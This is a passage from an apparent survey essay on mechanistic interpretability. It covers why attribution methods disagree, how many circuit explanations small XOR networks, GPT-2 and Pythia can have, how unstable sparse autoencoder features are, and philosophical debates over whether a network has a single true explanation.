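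An example with one input shows why. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference value is 0. Model A's score is x. Model B's score is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models score 0 at the reference value and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the input raises A's score and lowers B's. With more inputs, linearity lets us use the same pair of functions in a larger model that ignores the other inputs.

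The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its real value and that some reference values lie outside the range we are asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any way we choose near the example and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

An explanation is valid here if it satisfies completeness and linearity and correctly answers questions about small changes. No method is guaranteed to produce a valid explanation for every model in such a class.

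An attribution method might work well on real networks even without a guarantee for every model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the effect or which inputs had unusually large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was hard because it involved changing single pixels and used only approximate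 SHAP values.

People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. The theorem doesn't cover the XOR network, whose inputs are only on or off, but this reading fails there too. If both inputs are on and we replace absent inputs with 0, both Shapley values are 0, yet switching off either input would change the output.

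Despite the theorem, a Shapley value still correctly divides the difference in score. All the common methods work if the model is linear, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Researchers can also test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. This check has no false positives and finds over 90% of real effects.

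In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once if the inputs are collinear, meaning that they vary together. If two inputs nearly always agree, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change between runs, and a ranking that ties the two inputs is incomplete.

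### How much methods disagree in practice

The best-known measurements of disagreement come from Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

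Methods can agree much better than this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two of them, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, on a model that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They agreed strongly about which channels mattered most overall, and both ranked the same three highly. They agreed less about the details of some channels, such as the pulse. This is weak evidence about attributions in general, because the comparison focused on one randomly chosen event. The two methods are also closely related, since both divide up the difference between the model's output on an input and its output on reference inputs, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

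Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it is informative only if the methods use the same replacement values, the same definition of v and the same kinds of changes to the input. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them to match. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.

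Two methods that satisfy Shapley's axioms for the same v must give the same attributions, so any difference between them comes from approximation. The difference can be large, because an exact calculation needs the score for every group of inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion groups. LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME does give them if it weights its altered copies of the input in a particular way.

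Some shortcuts for computing Shapley values give results that depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Deep SHAP, another of Lundberg and Lee's methods, works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to the product of three inputs, all equal to 1, and set absent inputs to 0. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

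## How many valid explanations one network can have

Shapley's axioms determine one set of attributions once we have chosen the output and the replacement values. The usual tests for explanations of a network's internal workings can allow many more. When researchers listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks, thousands could pass. Language models are too large for a complete list, so researchers search them several times and compare the circuits or features they find.

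### Four places where uniqueness can fail

Méloux and colleagues asked whether applying the standard tests to every candidate explanation would leave only one. They considered two strategies, one that starts with a circuit and one that starts with an algorithm. Uniqueness can fail in two ways under each strategy.

| Strategy | How uniqueness can fail | Test the explanations pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Several circuits reproduce the behaviour | Circuit error of zero |
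| Circuit first | One circuit has several interpretations | A consistent map from activations to logic gates |
| Algorithm first | Several algorithms match the network | IIA of 100% |
| Algorithm first | One algorithm matches the network in several places | IIA of 100% |

Two explanations can both be right if they serve different purposes or simplify the network in different ways. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts between explanations that serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. They call two such explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

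### Every explanation of an XOR network

A network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, contained 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. A search found these circuits by trying every way of deleting units and connections and running what was left on its own.

They then interpreted each circuit one layer at a time. For each unit, they listed the logic gates whose values they could read off by comparing the unit's activation with a threshold. They did not count an interpretation as new if it only swapped 0 and 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

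For the other strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms, but tested every way of assigning each algorithm's variables to the network's units. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, with 159 perfect minimal mappings between them. A perfect mapping is minimal if no other perfect mapping already covers it.

Wider networks had many more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. This comparison leaves out the networks for which the search found no explanation of the permitted form.

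Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once, expecting that more gates would leave less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, but showed no clear change after that.

Changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations rose. Training for longer made little difference. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

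A follow-up study of similar networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly linked to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks had a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, which suggests that many circuits need not mean many mechanisms.

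Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

The complete searches covered only tiny networks, and limits on the searches probably made the counts too low. The main experiments tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Each interpretation of a circuit also assigned every gate to a single unit, which excludes variables spread over several units.

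### Where the large numbers come from

A count of 45,543 doesn't imply 45,543 rival theories of the network. Méloux and colleagues give more detail about a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. But of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, only four matched this network under interchange interventions, with 12 mappings in total. The two searches covered different candidates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the multiplicity comes from tests that don't use interventions.

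Most of the 12 mappings are variants of one another. The four formulas form two pairs whose members differ only in whether they describe a value or its opposite. Ignoring that difference leaves six mappings. Two units in the first hidden layer can each represent "x1 or x2", and two units in the second can each represent the answer. If we treat these units as interchangeable, only two explanations remain. One is the gate explanation from the first section. The other computes XOR in the second layer and then checks again that at least one input is on.

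Méloux and colleagues also list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network, which use only six different sets of thresholds. Interpretations with the same thresholds assign the same values to every unit on every real input, so they differ only in the names of the gates. For example, in one interpretation a unit computes "or", and in another it copies its first input. These two gates give different outputs only for a combination of values that no real input produces. The same is true of "A and not B" and "A and B differ".

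The thresholds vary because each hidden unit has three levels of activation, while the scheme allows only two values. One unit in the first layer is most active when neither input is on, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. A low threshold makes it represent "not both" and a higher threshold makes it represent "neither", and both readings are accurate. In a scheme that allowed three values, this unit would represent the number of inputs that are on, and all six sets of thresholds would be simplified versions of one description.

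This suggests four causes of multiple explanations:

| Cause | Example | Is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Describing a unit as "both inputs on" or as the opposite of "not both" | Yes |
| Redundant parts | Two units that each represent "x1 or x2" | Yes, for describing what the network computes, but not for switching a behaviour off |
| Different levels of detail | Reading a unit that counts inputs as "not both" or as "neither" | Yes, unless someone treats the simpler account as complete |
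| Incompatible algorithms | "A and not B" or "A and B differ" | No, because they predict different results for some interventions |

Redundant parts matter for control because removing one copy may leave another working, as Wang and colleagues found with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Incompatible algorithms are the only cause in the table that leaves us unsure what the network computes. We can often decide between them by intervening on the network, but only if we restrict the map, because both algorithms can pass the test when the map is unrestricted.

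Méloux and colleagues say that most of the explanations they counted are incompatible, but they also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which is often just redundancy. They didn't report how many explanations each cause accounts for. Their detailed examples suggest that harmless causes such as redundancy account for a large share, but those examples come from only one network.

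### Circuits in GPT-2 that share few connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task Wang and colleagues studied, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and other components, and the researchers set all connections outside it to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

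Both circuits ranked the right name higher every time. They contained 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks or variants, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for the names task and found only 11 connections common to all 20 circuits. They conclude that the task has no single mechanism and no indispensable core. But accuracy was over 90% with those 11 connections alone, and 86.7% with just three of them. Removing those three from the circuits they had found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. The overlap figures understate what the circuits have in common because they count every connection equally.

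The evidence against an indispensable core is more limited. The full model was still right at least 99.8% of the time after any one of the three connections was removed, but only about 31% of the time after any two were removed. Chen and colleagues found good circuits that avoided all three connections only when they divided the task into two sentence patterns and searched for each separately. The model may handle the two patterns in partly different ways, and so have no single circuit for the names task.

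The searches also had an easy target, since a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two targets. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when circuits only had to get the name right, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. We would expect this if a stricter test leaves fewer explanations.

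They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A model with 32,500 connections has 2³²⁵⁰⁰ subsets of them. The argument assumes that each connection adds roughly its own amount to the model's output, so a great many subsets will have nearly the same total. These subsets give the same answer, because the chosen name changes only if the total crosses a boundary. The argument explains why good circuits are plentiful, but doesn't show that the full model relies on each of them.

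Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are already active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which become important only after damage. But setting thousands of connections to zero is severe damage, so a circuit that works under those conditions might not have the same function in the intact model.

### When different circuits compute the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether circuits with different connections also work differently. In their main task, a model reads a sequence of unrelated words, some other words, and then the start of the first sequence again, and has to continue the repetition. For example, after "A B C D ... A B C", the right answer is "D".

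The task is the same whichever words appear in it, so they varied how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and drew three samples of text for each. They then searched for a circuit for each sample in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from an altered input barely changes the model's output.

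The average overlap between circuits ranged from 37% in the largest model to about 79% in the smallest. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, the search also kept more connections for rare words than for common ones. A researcher who looked only at the connections might conclude that these models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

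The other tests suggest that they don't. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The additions helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with words from that band, whereas specialised connections would have helped mainly with that band's words.

The circuits also had a shared core, but its accuracy depended on how strictly "shared" was defined. The connections found in all five conditions achieved only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuits. Keeping only the connections found in every condition can therefore miss a mechanism that most searches find.

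Interchange interventions gave the same result. The researchers copied internal activations from a text with words from one band into a text with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of texts from the same band and pairs from different bands. Circuits from different samples of one band were also interchangeable. Their accuracy on each other's texts was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own.

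To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules. The models learned to copy an answer from the text when given one cue, and to ignore the text and use a memorised table when given another. Removing groups of components confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit for the other.

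They repeated some of the tests on a grammar task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Connections specific to one frequency band were again 94% to 99% as beneficial on other bands as on their own. The result also doesn't seem to depend on one search method. Another method chose quite different connections, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three reasons why circuits differ:

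- The search is unstable, so small changes in the data affect which connections it keeps.
- Several sets of connections are equally good, and the search has to choose one.
- The model contains several independent pathways for the same task.

Their results support the first two directly. The third is possible, but they would have to disable several circuits in the same model to test it. They also treat each connection in a circuit as the same at every position in the text, so the models could still be specialised in ways the study can't detect.

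They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a chosen component, including those the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This helps separate stable structure from chance results of a single search, but a stable circuit may still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and blocks were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it. If the same components also appear in circuits for unrelated tasks, identifying them explains little about how the model does any one task.

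### Do twelve neurons have to act together?

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 "Lion King" neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz points out that this result doesn't show whether all 18 were necessary or whether other neurons would have had the same effect. Yavuz's second study tests similar cases in three smaller models.

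Yavuz uses questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept the 10 or 11 that each model answered correctly and with enough confidence. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

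Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The last column shows how often two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of those, flipped by each of two disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Replacing the full group was rarely necessary to flip one. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and for some other chains a single neuron was enough.

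These subsets probably aren't rival mechanisms. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz replaced more neurons, and a subset's effect was on average smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, as we would expect if the neurons partly duplicate one another. An answer flips once the combined effect exceeds the model's original preference for it, so when that preference is weak, two subsets can each flip the answer more easily.

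The results fit this account. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the model's preference was weaker, but only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff was chosen after looking at some of the data and the two groups contain different questions.

Yavuz gives other reasons for caution. The results cover only 12 neurons Yavuz had already selected, and neurons outside the group might also work. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the model's scores and didn't check the text it would write. The figure for Qwen fell from four chains to three after a correction that, among other changes, stopped counting ties. The models are also small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

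Part of the effect also did not depend on Simba. When Yavuz used activations from an unrelated two-step question instead, the model's preference for the right answer still fell by a median of 85% to 92%. Some subsets may therefore have flipped the answer mainly by disrupting the original one. But the same neurons had little effect when Yavuz tried to use them to change the answers to other chains, so the subsets were at least partly specific to their own questions.

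### Feature dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders, which produce the feature dictionaries described earlier, start from random weights. If a model had one natural set of features, dictionaries trained from different starting weights should contain the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed for the starting weights.

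The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the model's activations. They counted a feature as shared if both its vectors were paired with the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

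By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Some features with no close match in the other dictionary had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. People can therefore understand a feature that another training run would not find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a full list of the features the model really uses.

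Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than these figures imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature there. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

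The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

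Many features may be unstable because the choice of axes is arbitrary. Language models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. Many different sets of directions can describe that plane, so two dictionaries may describe the same plane with different directions. This relabelling is harmless unless someone treats each direction as a separate concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one dictionary spanned much the same region of activation space as those of another. They also created artificial data with known features, some of which lay in a single plane. These reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. This shows that the explanation can account for unstable features, but they don't claim that it accounts for every one in a real model.

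More training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. In their main setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words or word fragments. The measured overlap also depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) required a cosine above 0.9 and found that dictionaries with different seeds shared only about 20% of their features after training on 200 million activations. It found almost no overlap between dictionaries trained repeatedly on a small sample. We therefore can't learn much about a model from a single percentage unless we also know how long the dictionaries trained and what similarity threshold was used.

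### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Some types of dictionary are more stable than others. In the original type, training penalises the total strength of the active features. The TopK type keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these and two newer types on GPT-2:

| Type of dictionary | Features active at a time | Variation in activations explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
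|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The original type is by far the most stable, but it describes the activations least accurately. A dictionary chosen only for its stability could therefore be less faithful to the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by combining several dictionaries. They collected the features from separate training runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those most likely to reappear as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary TopK dictionary and nearly as accurate. The method requires training several dictionaries first, so it doesn't show that a single run could do as well.

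Other researchers have tried fixing features to typical examples from the data, arranging features in a set order, and training dictionaries on text the model itself generated. Gerasimov and colleagues cite reports that each method improved stability or consistency.

Stability is useful evidence because it can reveal failures that don't show up in the scores of feature descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. But agreement between dictionaries is easy to produce artificially. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had started every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

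Dictionaries of different sizes can contain different features even when dictionaries trained from different seeds match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one made it reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Adding others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated features that were already there.

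A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features may not be the simplest. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, with one active at a time. Both describe the activations perfectly, but training rewards dictionaries for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

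To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the features of the first. The second dictionary divided a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic features exists. They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

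## When two explanations are the same, and whether one must be chosen

A list of a network's valid explanations can contain the same explanation twice in different words. For the XOR network, "A and not B" means the same as "neither B nor not-A". "A and B differ" is a different explanation, because it implies a different result for one intervention. Before we ask whether a network has only one true explanation, we need a rule for deciding when two wordings express the same explanation.

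### Comparing explanations by the networks that fit them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. A network implements an explanation if the explanation is a causal abstraction of it under some permitted map. By this definition, the two wordings above are the same explanation, but "A and not B" and "A and B differ" are different explanations, because the original XOR network implements only the first.

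The rule requires a fixed level of detail and a restricted set of maps. Sun and Toneva prove that without these limits, any two networks with the same outputs share an explanation. For example, at the coarsest level, every XOR network has the explanation "it computes XOR". We could also build a network that runs the gate network and the cases network side by side and averages their outputs, and both networks' explanations would be true of it.

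Few explanations are exactly equivalent, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between explanations. For each network that implements one explanation, we find the nearest network that implements the other, and then do the same in reverse. The distance is the largest of these gaps.

This distance can be zero for explanations that are not equivalent under the original rule, because it compares networks only by their activations on ordinary inputs. Suppose we change the last step of the XOR network so that the output fires whenever h1 and h2 differ by at least 0.5, in either direction. The new network implements "A and B differ", but its activations are the same as the original's on all four inputs, so the gap between the two networks is zero. We could make or reverse this change in any network that implements either explanation, so the distance between the explanations is also zero, although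 they are not equivalent.

### Testing for equivalence without an explanation

Sun and Toneva's test, called Congruity, can compare two networks even if nobody knows how either works. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should have the same explanation as the original. It then checks whether a network resembles its own variant more than the other network. Two networks count as similar if a linear function can map the activations of each to those of the other.

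Let p₁ be the share of trials in which the first network is at least as similar to its own variant as to the second network, and let p₂ be the same share for the second network. Then

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the networks share an explanation, neither should tend to resemble its own variant more than the other's, so p₁ and p₂ are each about a half and the score is close to 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

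Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They trained 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that look for repeated numbers. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the test detected broad differences between algorithms as well as exact matches. However, they trained each set of 100 networks to reproduce the internal steps of one program, which probably made their activations more alike than those of networks that happen to learn the same algorithm.

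They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found that the Pythia models all solve this task in a similar way, which differs from GPT-2's. The test scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging, but models in one family also share a design and training data, and either could make their activations similar. If the result is right, researchers could explain a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion, though the test doesn't provide that explanation.

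Sun and Toneva support the test with a proof that networks with very different activations must have different explanations. Let d be the dissimilarity of the two networks' activations and Δ a limit on how much their outputs differ. Let δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's layers are from being linear translations of its output, and let c measure how much a small change in the network can change its activations. Then

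distance between explanations ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (c + 1)

But a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, because we can translate one network's activations into the other's through their outputs. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, so the bound never rules out equivalence. The evidence for this use of the test comes from the experiments.

### The argument for one true explanation

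When several explanations remain after we remove all the duplicates, realists hold that at most one is true. The XOR network gives a definite output when we force h2 on and h1 off, whether or not anyone tries it, so "A and not B" and "A and B differ" can't both be right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a more ambitious claim. They define a network's "ur-explanation" as an idealised account of its behaviour on some set of inputs, in terms of the internal structures it has learned. They say that this ur-explanation is unique, and they base their case on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to that argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories weren't at least roughly true. Their version has these steps:

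1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal structure didn't roughly correspond to structure in the world.
3. So a successful network contains real representations, and an ur-explanation in terms of them.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations are representations.
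5. This success would be a miracle if the researcher's explanation were far from the ur-explanation.
6. So the researcher's explanation is approximately the ur-explanation.
7. The ur-explanation is unique.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Steps 1 to 3 support the existence of at least one ur-explanation, but steps 4 to 6 would also apply to a second researcher with a different explanation. The argument needs the further premise that two different explanations can't both pass the tests in step 4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't give this premise, and the many valid explanations of small XOR networks are a reason to doubt it.

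We can repair the argument, but only for activations. If two explanations each predict every activation to within e, their predictions are within 2e of each other, so they nearly agree about the activations on those inputs. But more than one algorithm can produce the same activations. For example, "A and not B" and "A and B differ" predict exactly the same activations on all four inputs.

Step 5 also faces a familiar objection from the history of science. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it. Yet Fresnel thought that light waves travelled through an ether, which doesn't exist. Realists usually reply that the theory was right about the mathematics of waves, which produced the prediction. Similarly, an explanation of a network could be right about the structure that its successful predictions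 depend on and wrong about the rest.

Realists also have to choose a level of detail. "The network fires if exactly one input is on" and the gate explanation are both true. A realist can call them summaries of one fuller truth, but the fullest truth about the XOR network is its nine numbers, which are unique but explain very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. This is compatible with a single ur-explanation if people are choosing between approximations of it.

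### The argument for several

Pluralists think that a system can have several true explanations, and physics offers a well-known example. A weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point, and moves at speed v. In Lagrangian mechanics, we consider whole paths through time. The weight takes a path along which the total of

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

is stationary, meaning that a tiny change to the path doesn't change the total to first order. In Hamiltonian mechanics, we start with the weight's position and its momentum p = mv, and use the energy

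H = p²/2m + ½kx²

to work out how both change from one instant to the next. The position changes at a rate of p/m and the momentum at a rate of −kx. Both methods imply that mass times acceleration equals −kx, so they predict the same motion, although one selects an entire path and the other moves forward step by step.

A realist can reply that these are two forms of one explanation. For ordinary systems like this one, a standard mathematical procedure converts each form into the other, and both predict the same result if someone pushes the weight. The same systems fit both forms, so they would be equivalent by Sun and Toneva's rule. Philosophers of physics still disagree about whether the two forms attribute the same structure to the world. But the example doesn't help justify keeping two explanations of a network that predict different results for an intervention.

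Pluralists have a better argument, which is that people ask different questions. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. It proposes keeping, for each decision, a record that answers several legitimate questions separately and shows where the answers diverge. For example, someone repairing the XOR network might ask which unit turns the output off when both inputs are on, and the answer is h2. Someone affected by the output might ask what would have changed it, and the answer is switching off either input.

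Both answers are true, and they don't compete. A realist can accept this kind of pluralism and still insist that each question has only one correct answer. The harder cases are those where two explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail and disagree.

### Is prediction and control enough?

Pragmatists would accept any explanation that helps us predict and control a model. Their best argument is that we can measure how well an explanation does this, but have no separate way to measure whether it is true. If two explanations are equally useful, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

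The difficulty is that two explanations may agree on every test so far and disagree on inputs that nobody has tried. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose we have run the XOR network only on inputs of 0 and 1. One explanation is that it fires if its inputs differ. Another is that it fires if their sum is at least 0.5 and less than 1.5. Both are right on all four inputs, but they disagree on other numbers:

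| x1 | x2 | Network | "The inputs differ" | "The sum is at least 0.5 and less than 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation that fails on new inputs was never fully useful. But we often have to choose an explanation before we see the new inputs, and the first four runs give us no reason to prefer either one. The hidden units do give us a reason, because both units respond only to the sum. So anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations has a practical reason to find out how it works inside. Someone who will only ever use inputs of 0 and 1 can safely use either explanation.

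### Ways to narrow the set

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. But which one is simplest depends on the language we use to write them. Suppose the evidence fits both "A and not B", which is right, and "A and B differ", which is wrong. With only "and", "or" and "not" gates, the first takes two gates and the second takes four, so the simpler explanation is the right one. If the language also has a gate for "differ", the second takes only one gate, and choosing the simpler explanation gives the wrong answer.

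A theorem about description length limits this problem. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the description is. This constant matters little when explanations differ in length by thousands of bits, but it can easily change which of two short explanations is shorter. Preferring sparse explanations, those with few active parts, can also lead to the wrong answer, as in the example with colours and shapes.

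We could also require an explanation to account for every component. If a network has two units that each represent "x1 or x2", this rules out explanations that mention only one of them and leaves only the one that mentions both. The requirement can't be used to choose between the explanations "A and not B" and "A and B differ", since each gives both hidden units a role. It would also be very hard to meet for a large model with hundreds of thousands of active neurons.

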